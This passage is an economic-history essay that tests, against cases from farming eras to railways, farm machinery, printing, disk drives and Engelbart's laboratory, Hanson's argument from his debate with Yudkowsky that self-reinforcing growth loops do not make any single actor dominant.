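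Hanson instead divides growth into separate modes. In his model, the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting era and every 909 years in the farming era, and is moving toward doubling every 6.3 years in the industrial era. When he wrote, it was doubling about every 15 years, which he attributed to a slow transition that was only half complete. He argues that farming replaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for the same land and labour, while the shift to industry was gradual because industry and farming helped each other. Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for a single accelerating curve, but it has more adjustable parameters.

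Hanson's early data are no more reliable than Kremer's. He replaced some of the oldest population figures with newer estimates, including one of half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BC. Roodman points out that multiplying the density and land area behind that estimate gives almost 10 million people.

Archaeology may eventually improve on these guesses. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicts that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites early stone-tipped spears and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan as support. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* describes repeated waves of accelerating growth over roughly the last 12,000 years and attributes them to feedback between population and innovation. *A model of long-term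 population growth* summarises three decades of fieldwork and reports roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, among both farmers and foragers. Declines interrupted this growth, and some populations stayed about the same size for centuries or even millennia. Neither pattern looks much like one smooth curve, although a strong feedback loop with large random shocks could produce something similar.

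If growth did accelerate for 10,000 years, that is the best support for Hanson's claim about dominance, because the loop between people and ideas grew stronger all that time and still nobody became dominant. His own theory of separate eras supports the claim less. Growth within an era is steady, so there was less reason to expect leads to widen, and the real tests were the two transitions, to farming and to industry. Garfinkel's doubts also weaken the example. If the loop was weak before 1500, its failure to make anyone dominant is unsurprising and provides little evidence about stronger loops.

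### Falling birth rates

Population growth and new ideas no longer reinforce each other as they once did. In Kremer's full model, income per person starts to rise once technology improves faster than population can grow. At higher incomes people have fewer children, so population growth slows just as ideas become plentiful. Galor attributes much of the change to education, arguing that as technology made schooling more valuable, parents had fewer children and spent more on each. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Average births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s.

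Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth accelerated for 10,000 years because extra output led to more people, and so more inventors. In his account, growth in the richest countries has held steady for about 150 years because extra output now mostly makes people richer and no longer automatically increases the number of inventors. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) still treats population growth as the fundamental driver of long-run growth, although its model allows for cases in which better technology makes up for a shrinking population.

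The change removed a safeguard against dominance. Before it, population growth absorbed most of any economic gain, leaving a leader little to invest. Since then, average world income has risen about fourteenfold in two centuries, and a firm or state can invest a large surplus in machines and research. Leaders can now compound their gains much faster than ancient kings could, so how quickly their ideas reach rivals matters much more.

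## Falling transport costs and larger markets

Cheaper transport can help both a leader and its rivals. It lets the best workshops sell to more customers, but ships and trains also carry the people, books and machines that rivals learn from.

The growth loop starts when falling transport costs let firms sell further away. Suppose a brewery can deliver beer up to 50 kilometres away before haulage makes it more expensive than local beer. If haulage costs halve, the limit rises to 100 kilometres and the area inside it quadruples. With four times as many customers, the brewery can afford large vats and specialist workers who would previously have been idle half the week. Its cost per litre falls, so it can sell even further away. When makers of rails, engines and ships also gain customers and cut their costs in this way, the next railway or ship costs less to build.

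More traffic can also make transport cheaper directly, because it can fill larger ships, which cost less to run per tonne than small ones. The economists Ganapati and Wong list economies of scale in shipping, along with containers and jet aircraft, among the causes of the growth in goods transport since the Second World War. The volume of world trade was 43 times larger in 2021 than in 1950.

### A model of the world since the year 1000

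*The Globe as a Network* (Delventhal, 2017) models the part of the loop in which cheaper transport leads to growth. The model divides the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 2,249 cells, each with a population, farmland of a certain quality and a stock of ideas. Farm output depends mainly on soil and climate, and other output depends on ideas. Population growth and new ideas reinforce each other, much as in Kremer's model, and people can move to richer cells.

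Transport costs determine how easily goods, migrants and ideas travel between cells. Delventhal bases them on medieval England, where wheat rose in price by about 8% for every 111 kilometres overland, and coastal shipping cost an eighth as much. At those rates, wheat would double in price over 1,000 kilometres overland but rise by only about 9% along a calm coast, not counting loading costs. He bases the speed of ideas on the spread of Indian numerals, which took about 350 years to get from Baghdad to Pisa.

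In the model, if transport costs are above a threshold, population growth absorbs the gains from new ideas and the world stagnates. Below the threshold, population and income both keep growing. To locate it, Delventhal builds a table of how much the people in each cell add to living standards in every other cell, through trade and through ideas that spread. He takes the table's largest eigenvalue, which is roughly the factor by which a benefit grows when it passes once through the whole network. This eigenvalue is similar to Yudkowsky's k, but for the whole world instead of one laboratory.

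If crowding outweighs the advantages of a larger population, lasting growth is impossible, however far transport costs fall. If the advantages are stronger, lasting growth can begin even while transport is expensive, provided the world starts with enough people and ideas.

Delventhal starts with a stagnant world in the year 1000 and lowers transport costs based on historical patterns. By 1500, water transport costs 40% less and land transport 10% less, and most of the extra cost of crossing rough seas has disappeared. Both costs then stay the same until 1750 and fall to a fifth of their original level by 2000. In the simulation, world population rises from 260 million to 6 billion, and incomes start growing rapidly around 1800. Europe leads because it has good access to water and the early savings were mostly on water transport.

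In the model, income gaps between regions widen during the 19th century almost exactly as they did in reality. They then narrow too much, and by 2000 they are 43% as large as the real ones on Delventhal's measure. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand grow too slowly, while sub-Saharan Africa catches up too fast. In his thesis, *Population and Income Across Time and Space* (2018), he adds that Europe's lead over the world average grows less than it really did. He suggests that a shared language with Britain, or better protection of property, may explain some of these errors.

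The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Delventhal chose the size of the cost reductions partly to reproduce the broad pattern of growth. He also sets these reductions outside the model, so it does not test whether growth makes transport cheaper. The model is built so that the simulated world would have remained stagnant if transport costs had stayed at their level in the year 1000. Delventhal's 2019 version uses 16,000 smaller cells and gives each place its own efficiency in farming and modern industry, to separate the effects of transport from those of local conditions.

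In the long run, every place in the model grows at the same rate, because ideas eventually reach all places that trade connects, directly or indirectly. Europe gets ahead but does not keep pulling away. This only weakly supports Hanson, because the model could hardly have produced a dominant actor. It has no states or armies, its firms make no profit, and nobody can keep an idea secret forever.

### How industry gathers and then spreads

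Delventhal's regions differ in soil and coastline, but Krugman and Venables (1995) show in *Globalization and the Inequality of Nations* that a rich core and a poor periphery can emerge even from two identical regions, North and South.

Factories in their model buy parts from one another, so a region with more factories is a better place to buy and sell parts, which attracts still more factories. When transport is very expensive, this has little effect because factories need to be near their customers in both regions. Once transport is cheap enough, one region can supply both. Industry then gathers in one region, say the North, and real wages rise there and fall in the South. If transport becomes cheaper still, being near suppliers matters less and the South's low wages matter more. Factories move back and wages converge, in some cases because wages in the North fall.

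Let t be the number of units a firm must send for one to arrive. An even split of industry becomes unstable when t falls below

t* = [(1+μ)/(1−μ) × (σ(1+μ)−1)/(σ(1−μ)−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here μ (mu) is the share of factories' costs that goes to parts and other manufactured inputs, and σ (sigma) measures how readily buyers switch between products. A low σ goes with large economies of scale. In the main example, μ is 0.5 and σ is 5, so t* is about 1.9, and industry gathers once transport uses up less than about 47% of a shipment. If μ is only 0.3, t* is 1.42 and transport has to be much cheaper. If factories buy nothing from one another, industry never gathers.

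Krugman and Venables thought it highly likely that other factors, such as changes in production technology, had historically mattered more than falling transport costs. Knowledge alone can produce a similar pattern. In Lindner and Strulik's (2015) model, knowledge spreads through a network of countries, and world inequality first rises and then falls, with some countries overtaking others.

The core is a region full of competing firms, so its success does not make any single actor dominant. But its governments might try to preserve its lead. Krugman and Venables simulate a 33% tariff on manufactured imports by the core, which they call the North. The tariff keeps Northern wages higher and Southern wages lower than under free trade. This only works if Northern countries act as a single trade bloc. If they also taxed imports from each other, their factories would pay more for parts and Northern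 industry would suffer.

### Who gained from American railways

Railway companies often built lines to places that were already growing, which makes it hard to measure what the railways themselves were worth. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) address this by calculating each county's "market access", which rises when large markets become cheaper to reach. A new line hundreds of kilometres away can improve a county's access even if nobody lays track nearby. Their study covers farming and estimates that the loss from having no railways in 1890 would have been 3.2% of national output.

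Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) apply the same approach to manufacturing in *Growth Off the Rails*, using county census records from 1860 to 1880. They compare counties whose market access grew by different amounts, while controlling for local railway building. They also check the result using access to waterways, since counties with good access had less to gain from trains. When a county's market access grew by one standard deviation more (a fairly typical difference between counties), its productivity rose by about 20% more.

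Most of this gain came from producing more, not from better methods. Factories were using less labour, material and equipment than was efficient, perhaps because they had trouble borrowing. An extra dollar spent on these inputs therefore produced more than a dollar's worth of goods, and railways gave factories a reason to spend more on them.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that without railways, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower if the population had been the same size, and 27% lower if fewer people had settled in the country. They think the smaller population is plausible given how many residents were immigrants. The second calculation assumes that railways left workers no better off, so the gain takes the form of a larger economy.

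Railway companies received little of the benefit. The study estimates that the $8 billion invested in railways returned 48% a year to society. The companies captured 7% of that return, or about 3.4% a year on their capital. The 7% figure seems to depend on the larger estimate of the railways' effect. US output was around $12 billion in 1890, so the smaller estimate implies a total benefit of little more than $1 billion a year. The companies' share would then be closer to a fifth, which still leaves most of the gains to others.

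The evidence for specialisation is weaker. Counties with better market access did not concentrate on fewer industries or shift from farming to manufacturing. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also cite a general view that large factories in this period were about as efficient as small ones. Railways clearly enlarged the American economy, but specialised production and large plants may have mattered less than the usual account of the loop suggests.

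### Why one city does not absorb the rest

In Krugman and Venables's model, low wages eventually draw factories back to the South because workers cannot move north. Workers can move within a country, however, and in an earlier Krugman model with mobile workers, industry gathered in one region and stayed there. Cities are therefore a harder test of the claim that self-reinforcing growth does not produce a single dominant actor. A large city gives employers more choice of workers and workers more choice of employers, so each arrival makes the city more attractive to the next. Yet the world's largest city has only about half a percent of the world's people.

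Hanson used cities to parody the idea of an intelligence explosion in his post *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010), which appears in the debate book by Yudkowsky, Hanson and colleagues. In his scenario, brilliant theorists work out why cities succeed and design a far better one. Each improvement attracts more people and makes further improvements more valuable, until the designers have the resources to conquer everyone else. Hanson did not think this was worth worrying about, because good cities depend on getting many details right and technology improves gradually, so no city suddenly becomes far better than the others.

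This argument about lumpiness explains why no city suddenly pulls ahead, but not what stops a city with a small advantage from slowly attracting everyone. The usual answer is crowding. Suppose, as an invented example, that pay rises by 3.5% each time a city's population doubles, and that travel and high rents take 5% of pay in a city of one million. That share doubles whenever the population quadruples, because a city with four times the area is twice as wide.

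| Population | Pay | Share lost to travel and rent | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 5% | 95 |
| 4 million | 107 | 10% | 96 |
| 16 million | 115 | 20% | 92 |
| 64 million | 123 | 40% | 74 |
| 400 million | 135 | 100% | 0 |

Residents do best when the city has about 3 million people. If the costs of crowding halve, perhaps because of better trains, the best size rises to about 13 million. Cheaper transport can therefore make cities much bigger without removing the limit on their size.

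Some of what residents lose to crowding goes to landowners, who can charge more as the city becomes more attractive. High rents drive out firms that don't need to be in the centre, and smaller cities compete for them with cheaper land. Cities also copy one another. London opened the first underground railway in 1863, and by 1904 Budapest, Boston, Paris and New York all had their own. Better links between places don't necessarily favour the biggest city. *Drivers of Concentration* models 1,611 places in 192 countries and finds that trade integration can reduce the share of a country's population living in its largest place.

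Even a city that kept growing would not be a single actor, because its landowners, employers and residents each have their own plans. New York's government, for example, cannot make them pool their profits to buy up another city. If one company owned all of a city's land, it could collect the rents and reinvest them, which would be much closer to the loop in Hanson's parody. A city-state such as Venice, with its own government and fleet, also came closer to being an actor. But crowding limits cities because land is scarce and rival, so their history is weaker evidence about loops that need little land.

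### The power of railway and shipping companies

Some railway and shipping companies had great power over the places they served. A farmer with only one railway nearby had to pay what it charged. American railways sometimes charged more for a short trip on such a line than for a longer one between cities where they had competition. Shipping companies formed cartels to fix freight rates. In Central America, the United Fruit Company owned plantations, railways and ships, and had great influence over governments. Cheaper transport may also favour large firms in general, as it does in the simple computer model in *Globalization in a nutshell*.

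This power was strongest where customers had no alternative, and new transport links often provided one. Hornbeck and Rotemberg note that counties on navigable rivers could lose some of their formerly captive customers because of railways. Railway profits were also small relative to the economy. On the study's figures, all American railways together made a profit of about $270 million a year, or roughly 2% of national output, so even a single owner of them all would have been far from dominant.

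A single owner could have charged much more, but governments helped to prevent that. Congress began regulating railways in 1887, and in 1904 the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Northern Securities, a company that combined the main railways of the American Northwest. The economics of transport therefore only partly explains why no railway company became more powerful. The companies also depended on states for charters, land and the protection of their property. A state with a strong navy, such as Britain, could gain far more power from cheap shipping than any shipping company could.

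## Better farm equipment and newly opened land

Cheaper transport brought settlers to the North American prairies, but many of their ploughs did not work there. The heavy soil stuck to cast-iron blades, and the ploughman had to keep stopping to scrape it off. In 1837 John Deere, a blacksmith in Illinois, made a plough with a polished steel blade that the soil slid off. A family could then plough more land than it could harvest, because ripe wheat soon drops its grain and a worker with a sickle cut perhaps half an acre a day. The horse-drawn reaper that Cyrus McCormick patented in 1834 cut ten acres or more a day.

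In the 1830s a farmer and his son could manage about 15 acres of grain, according to the History News Network, and by the 1890s two farmers could manage more than 250 acres of wheat. The petrol tractor, which first worked well in the field in 1892, later freed existing farmland by replacing horses and mules, which had been eating the crops from about a quarter of American cropland.

In the third of Hanson's four loops, better equipment makes more land workable, and that land yields a surplus of food. The surplus feeds people who leave farming, some of whom make more equipment. New farms also gave equipment makers new customers, and in 1847 McCormick moved his business from Virginia to Chicago to be near them.

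In 1820, 72% of American workers were in farming, according to Historical Statistics of the United States (2006). In 1860 the share was 58%, according to Friends of LBL's *Historical Timeline*. The later shares below come from the Illinois State Museum's *Mechanization of Farming*, and the hours of labour come from Farm Equipment's *Productivity of Agriculture Has Continuously Improved* (2014) and Goleta History's *Crop Production Advancements*.

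| Period | Hours per 100 bushels of wheat | Hours per 100 bushels of corn | Farm share of US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–30 | 250–300 | – | 72% |
| 1850–60 | – | 70–90 | 58% |
| 1890 | 40–50 | 35–40 | 43% |
| 1930 | – | 15–20 | 21% |
| 1980s | – | 3 | a few per cent |

The early machines saved labour but not land, so until yields rose, feeding more people meant farming more land. A hundred bushels of wheat took five acres in 1830 and still took five in 1890. A hundred bushels of corn took two and a half acres until the 1930s. Better seed and fertiliser later cut that to just over one acre.

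Grubler (1992), in *Technology and Global Change*, estimates that North America added 129 million hectares of cropland between 1850 and 1920, more than five times the area of the United Kingdom. It added only 27 million between 1920 and 1950, and lost 3 million between 1950 and 1980. He warns that such figures are rough, but they suggest that the expansion of farmland, one half of the loop, had largely stopped by 1950. After that, harvests grew mainly through higher yields. Grubler calculates that at 1950 yields, the world would have needed 2 billion hectares of cropland in 1980 instead of 1.5 billion.

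Equipment was only one reason why farming spread. Grubler also stresses railways, steamships and demand for exports, and he describes how German settlers cleared forests across eastern Europe from the 11th century with much simpler tools. The effect of equipment on labour is easier to see. Gardner (2006) reports in *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century* that the United States produced seven times as much farm output as in 1900 with a third of the labour, or about 21 times as much per worker.

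### The treadmill

Farmers did not keep most of this gain. In 1958 the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane explained why by comparing farming to a treadmill, on which people must keep adopting new methods just to stay where they are. Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation* sets out the steps. The first farmers to adopt a better method earn a windfall, because they produce more or spend less while the price is still high. As others copy them, total output rises and the price falls. Anyone still using the old method then earns less for the same work, and must adopt the new one or eventually give up.

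The price can fall a long way. No single farm can control it, and people don't eat much more just because food is cheaper.

Suppose 10,000 farms each grow 1,000 bushels of wheat at a cost of $700 and sell them for $1 a bushel. A new machine raises a farm's output to 1,200 bushels and saves enough on hired workers to pay for itself, so costs stay at $700. The price stays at $1 if only one farm buys the machine, but when nearly all of them do, output rises by about 20% and the price has to fall to 70 cents before buyers will take the extra wheat.

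| Who has the machine | Price per bushel | Income with it | Income without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1.00 | – | $300 |
| One farm | $1.00 | $500 | $300 |
| Nearly every farm | $0.70 | $140 | $0 |

Each farm does better by buying the machine, whatever the others do, yet farmers' combined income falls by more than half. Buyers used to pay $10 million for 10 million bushels and now pay $8.4 million for 12 million. If some farmers quit and the rest took over their land at the same cost, only about 4,700 farms could earn $300 again, each more than twice the original size.

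Whether farmers gain depends on how buyers respond to price, but consumers gain either way (University of Wisconsin lecture slides, 2019). If the extra wheat could be sold abroad and the price fell only to 91 cents, each farm would earn $392 and farmers would share in the gain.

American history broadly fits this account. Gardner finds that the real price of farm products to consumers halved over the 20th century while the number of farms fell sharply. But the remaining farm households were far richer than those of the early 1900s, even relative to other households, so the treadmill did not keep all of them poor.

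The rapid spread of new farm technology made a lasting lead very difficult. Hybrid maize, the classic example, spread from a few Iowa farms to nearly all of them in little more than a decade. A farm that used such a head start to grow ten percentage points a year faster than its neighbours for 12 years would roughly triple in size relative to them. If it began as one of 10,000 equal farms, it would still account for only about 0.03% of the total.

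### International Harvester

Farmers bought their machines from manufacturers, so any farmer's neighbours could buy the same ones. The manufacturers were in a stronger position because they owned the designs. In principle, one of them could have followed UberTool's plan, keeping the best reapers for its own farms and underselling other farmers. McCormick sold his reapers instead, and after his original patent expired in 1848 he faced many competitors.

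In 1902 five farm-equipment makers, including McCormick's firm and its main rival, Deering, merged to form International Harvester. Together they made more than 85% of the harvesting machines in the United States. Iowa PBS's *Tractor Wars* puts the new company's business at $100 million a year, compared with $3 million for Deere. By 1917 International Harvester was larger than Ford or General Motors and as large as all its farm-equipment rivals combined, according to the American Business History Center's *Whatever Became of International Harvester*.

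International Harvester's share of the harvester market was already falling, from about 77% in 1911 to 66.6% in 1919 and 64.1% in 1923, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1927 ruling in an antitrust case against the company. The government had brought the case in 1912, and a lower court ordered the company's break-up in 1914. A 1918 settlement replaced that order with milder terms. Harvester could have only one dealer in each town, and it had to sell three of its five brands of harvester to other manufacturers.

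The dealer rule hurt Harvester most. The company had often signed exclusive contracts with several dealers in a town, which left its rivals with nobody to sell their machines. Under the settlement it lost almost 5,000 dealers, who had bought more than $17 million of its equipment the year before, and many of them switched to competitors. Deere's sales manager testified that the rule "struck the crux of the whole situation".

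The timing suggests that the settlement was not the only cause. Harvester had lost about eight points of market share before the government sued. The lower court thought its share had fallen to about 64% by the time of the settlement. If so, almost all of the decline came before the settlement, but the Supreme Court found the evidence for 1918 too vague to say. Rivals had meanwhile begun selling full ranges of equipment, so a farmer who bought a rival's plough might buy its harvester too. The lawsuit may also have made Harvester more cautious before any court ruled. One of the three lower-court judges dissented, believing that Harvester still dominated the trade and set prices that the others followed.

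Antitrust law weakened Harvester's hold on one product but did not stop the company from later leading in tractors. In the 1920s Henry Ford won about three-quarters of the tractor market, then stopped making tractors in America in 1928. By 1929 Harvester had 52% of the market for all-purpose tractors and Deere had 21%, according to Farm Collector.

Deere overtook International Harvester in the 1960s. Farm Equipment's *1960s a Landmark Decade* (2013) treats Harvester's 560 and 660 tractors as a turning point, and the company had to recall the 560 after its rear gears failed. Farm Equipment's *International Harvester's Farmall Plant Marks 38th Anniversary of Final Tractor Production* (2023) attributes Harvester's later collapse to high labour costs and to spreading money across too many expensive businesses. If the Iowa PBS figures are right, Deere closed a gap of about 33 to 1 in some sixty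 years, which meant growing almost six percentage points a year faster than Harvester. Some of that growth came from buying other equipment makers.

### Deere's power today

Deere now leads a market that is at least as concentrated. *Agricultural Equipment Sector Update* (2026), by the advocacy group Farm Action, cites 2018 figures that give Deere 53% of the US market for large tractors and 60% for combine harvesters. Adding the next two makers, CNH and AGCO, brings those shares to 95% and 97%. The *Amended Complaint* (2025) filed by the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, alleges that rivals generally follow Deere when it raises prices.

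The complaint is mainly about repairs. A modern tractor can have more than 20 small computers, and a mechanic needs Deere's software to reprogram them. The FTC alleges that Deere gave the full version only to its authorised dealers, which let them charge more for repairs that nobody else could do. Farmers could buy a weaker version for $3,160 a year. A Deere employee wrote that the price would be "cost prohibitive for nearly all customers", but that the company could no longer be accused of not offering it.

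In July 2026 the FTC and five states announced a settlement that requires Deere to offer farmers and independent mechanics the same repair tools as its dealers for ten years. Deere had already agreed to pay $99 million to settle a separate case brought by farmers. Both settlements were still awaiting final approval that month, according to Farm Action. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* gives an estimate of roughly $395 per farmer from the $99 million after legal fees.

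According to a court document quoted in Tsai's *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026), the settlement fund would repay 26% to 53% of the overcharges. That implies overcharges of roughly $190 million to $380 million since 2018. Deere's large-machinery division made $7 billion in operating profit in 2023 alone, so on these figures the overcharges were only a small part of its profits. Concentration also doesn't clearly explain why machinery prices rose 73.9% between 2011 and June 2026. farmdoc daily (2026) cites supply problems, steel costs and strong farm incomes.

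Deere has power over farmers who own its machines, since switching brands can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But it depends on what farmers can afford. *The U.S. Farm Machinery & Equipment Market* (Mashange, 2026) describes how demand for machinery fell along with grain prices and farm incomes in 2025, and the big manufacturers had to adjust. The division's worldwide sales of $26.8 billion in 2023 equaled about 0.03% of world output, so Deere is far from being a dominant actor.

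### Who lost the land

Much of the land that settlers opened already had people living on it, so saying that the gains from this loop "spread" leaves out those people's losses. The United States took this land through war, forced removal and treaties that it often broke. The Homestead Act of 1862 then offered settlers 160 acres each if they worked the land for five years. From 1887 the government divided many reservations into individual plots and opened much of the remainder to settlers. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million by 1934.

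Native Americans taught the settlers at Jamestown to grow corn in 1609. Both groups could then grow it, but any field the settlers gained was lost to someone else. In the South, Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin made cotton profitable far inland, and planters forced enslaved people to clear and work the new fields.

Because land is rival, a state that seizes it can deny its benefits to competitors, which is much harder to do with an idea. The United States became a great power partly by seizing land, but other states were expanding at the same time. By Grubler's figures, North America accounted for about a third of the cropland added worldwide between 1850 and 1920, while Oceania and the lands of the later Soviet Union together accounted for about a quarter. None of these states could stop the others from buying or copying reapers.

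Cheap grain from the new lands also hurt farmers elsewhere. British wheat prices fell by half in the last quarter of the 19th century, which helped workers who bought bread but ruined many wheat farmers.

In the United States, the farmers who left were often those with the least land and money. The Black share of American farm operators fell from 14% in 1920 to 4% in 1969. *King and Cochrane* (Hutchins and De Marinis, 2025) links this decline to both the treadmill and racial discrimination in policies on land, education and financial aid. Farmers who could not get loans could not buy the machines their neighbours had, but still had to sell at the lower price.

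## Cheaper storage of information

Hanson's fourth loop starts with the cost of keeping records. Suppose a bakery chain could save $60 a week by knowing how many loaves each shop throws away, but collecting the figures takes $100 of clerks' time, so the chain does not collect them. If the cost falls to $50, it starts collecting, and it can then compare its shops, copy the best one and pay a bonus to managers who waste little. Each further fall in cost makes another set of records worth keeping, and records, unlike land, can be copied for any number of users. The loop reinforces itself if some of the savings or knowledge go into making records cheaper still, as when a disk drive maker studies its own test records to learn why drives fail.

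The first half of this loop is very old. Most of the earliest known texts, from Mesopotamia shortly before 3000 BC, are accounts of grain, animals and labour, which let temples and palaces keep track of more than any official could remember. The second half was weak for most of history. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate book, Sotala gives Yudkowsky's view that writing helped discoveries accumulate faster, but that people rarely improved writing, so they could not keep repeating the gain. Hanson doubted that writing did much even for farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farmers.

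Paper made records cheaper. Paper mills were working in Muslim Spain and Sicily in the 10th century and had reached Germany by the early 15th. The historian Paul Dover argues on the History Unplugged Podcast that cheap paper and a huge increase in handwriting would have transformed Europe's use of information even without the printing press. Merchants kept their ledgers by hand, though many of them learned how to do it from printed texts.

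### Printing and the growth of cities

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450, and over the next 50 years the price of books fell by two-thirds. Economists have found no effect of the press in national figures for productivity or income. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Jeremiah Dittmar (2011) looked for an effect in cities instead.

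By 1500, 205 cities had a press, about one in nine of those in Dittmar's data. He compares their growth with that of other cities, allowing for differences in size, location, universities, political status and the security of property. The cities with presses had grown no faster than the rest in the century before 1500. From 1500 to 1600, they grew by about 21% more (0.19 log points), which would mean that printing accounted for 18% of all city growth in that period.

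Printers may simply have picked cities that were about to do well, so Dittmar also uses each city's distance from Mainz. At first only a few men there knew how to print, and those who left to set up presses were more likely to settle nearby. Distance from Mainz predicted a city's growth only after the press existed. When Dittmar counts only the differences in adoption that distance explains, the effect rises to 78%. This estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from almost no effect to a tripling of the city's population. As a check, he repeats the exercise with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and finds no clear effect for any of them.

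Most of the gain was in ports. Among seaports, the estimated advantage of having a press was fourfold, although the comparison included only 16 ports with presses. In cities without a port, the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Dittmar's explanation is close to Hanson's loop. Between 1480 and 1550, presses published hundreds of manuals that taught merchants to calculate interest, profit shares and exchange rates. The first published description of double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction in two accounts so that errors show up, appeared in 1494. Such skills were most valuable in places with long-distance trade. Cities also gained from having their own press because books were heavy and easily damaged by damp, and transporting them 360 kilometres could add 20% to their price.

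### Why no printer came to rule

Gutenberg tried to keep his method secret. When one of his early partners died, he sent a servant to the man's home to take a press apart and destroy the evidence before the heirs could get it. The hardest part to copy was the type, which needed an exact mixture of lead, tin and antimony. But apprentices took the secret with them when they left, and most of the men who founded Europe's early presses had trained with Gutenberg, his partners, or their former apprentices. In 1540 the *Pirotechnia*, an Italian book on metalworking, explained how to cast type.

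A full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, so a new printer usually needed a backer. Little else kept competitors out, since the trade was too new for the guilds to regulate. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* tracks more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 European cities between 1454 and 1600. When an owner died early, the firm's output fell sharply, but new firms entered and competition in the city increased for a long time afterwards.

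Many cities had only one printer at a time, and local monopolies kept books expensive. Dittmar and Skipper Seabold report in the LSE Business Review that book prices in a city fell by 25% when one more firm entered. Across Europe, prices fell by 2.4% a year for over a century, or about 90% in all.

Most of the value went to readers. A merchant who learned from a manual how to convert currencies paid for the book once and profited from every later trade. Scholars also gained. In a preliminary paper, *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, Dittmar (2019) finds that the median professor at an Italian university earned about as much as a skilled worker before printing and twice as much afterwards. Authors earned little directly from their books, because piracy was widespread and their legal rights were weak. Printers could not have followed UberTool's plan of keeping the best tools in-house,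 because a press is profitable only if it makes many copies, and rivals can read those copies once they are sold.

### From the first disk drive to 2026

IBM built the first commercial disk drive, RAMAC, with bookkeeping in mind. According to the Computer History Museum (2010), the name stood for Random Access Method of Accounting and Control. The museum's *1956* describes a unit that weighed over a ton, held 3.75 megabytes and leased for $750 a month. According to Tech Monitor, IBM told customers that the drive would let them see their business as it was at that moment instead of hours or weeks earlier. Its engineers could have fitted in more storage, but the marketing department objected because it did not know how to sell it, and customers still had to discover what else was worth recording.

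| Year | Price of a gigabyte of disk storage |
|---|---|
| 1956 | $10,000,000 |
| 1981 | $300,000 |
| 1990 | $10,000 |
| 2000 | $10 |
| 2010 | $0.10 |
| 2018 | $0.025 |
| 2025 | about $0.025 |
| September 2026 | about $0.05 |

The first price comes from History of Information's *IBM 305 RAMAC at U.S. Army Red River Arsenal*. The prices for 1981 to 2010 are Ivan Smith's, as reproduced in The Mary Sue's *The Cost of a Gigabyte Over the Years*. They probably come from *Historical Notes*, which gives most prices in Canadian dollars, but the fall is so large that exchange rates and inflation hardly matter. The 2018 price is for an 8-terabyte drive that HumanProgress found at $199.27. The last two are based on prices for drives of the same capacity in Gear Live's *A 2TB SSD Now Costs $400* (2026).

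On these figures, the price halved about every five years until 1981, every 16 months from then until 2010, and every four years until 2018. It then stayed flat for seven years. In the year to September 2026 it doubled, which Gear Live attributes to AI data centres buying up the supply. ITdaily's *SSD and HDD prices are skyrocketing* reports an average rise of 46% in Europe over four months, though it treats AI's role as less certain. If the feedback loop had kept strengthening, the price should have fallen faster and faster. It did for a few decades, but then the loop ran into limits. The recent shortage also shows a limit to sharing, because nonrival information has to be stored on disks, and large buyers can outbid small ones for the available supply.

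IBM had a near-monopoly in some computer markets when it launched RAMAC, but it did not keep control of storage. An antitrust settlement in 1956 required it to license its patents and to sell its machines as well as lease them. Engineers left IBM to start rival firms. One of them, Al Shugart, co-founded the company that became Seagate. IBM eventually sold its disk-drive business to Hitachi. By then, IBM's customers had used the drives to improve banks, airlines and factories that IBM did not own.

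### Douglas Engelbart's laboratory

Printers and drive makers sold their products to anyone who would pay. Engelbart's laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute is a better test of UberTool's plan, because its main purpose was to build tools that would help its own staff build better ones.

Engelbart set out the idea in a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. At the time, most computer users handed in a stack of punched cards and waited for the results. Engelbart wanted to train people to work at a screen, with the computer helping at every step of their thinking and writing. His team would be the first users, and would use each tool to help design the next.

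He led a skilled team for many years, and in December 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco what it had built. The demonstration included the first public showing of a computer mouse, along with on-screen text editing, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text on which the web is based. It became known as the "Mother of All Demos".

In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and his team broke up. Several members went to Xerox's new research centre nearby, where engineers developed the mouse further and combined it with windows and icons. The Stanford Research Institute held the patent on the mouse and, by Engelbart's later account, licensed it to Apple for about $40,000. The mouse spread around the world, but neither Engelbart nor his laboratory gained much power or money from it.

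Hanson thought that Engelbart's laboratory had nearly everything an UberTool would need, including a very general technology, unusually tight loops and a founder who was years ahead of his field. But its tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a preview of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because he already had many of the key ideas and one laboratory could not supply the thousands of small improvements that Hanson thought most tools need.

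Yudkowsky thought the tools added too little to the team's ability to invent. Suppose Engelbart expected screen editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, because the computer doesn't help with the hard part, thinking of good sentences and arguments. Yudkowsky suspected that Engelbart had made this mistake about thought in general. He also thought that Engelbart had designed for users as able as himself, and that no software could turn an average user into another Engelbart.

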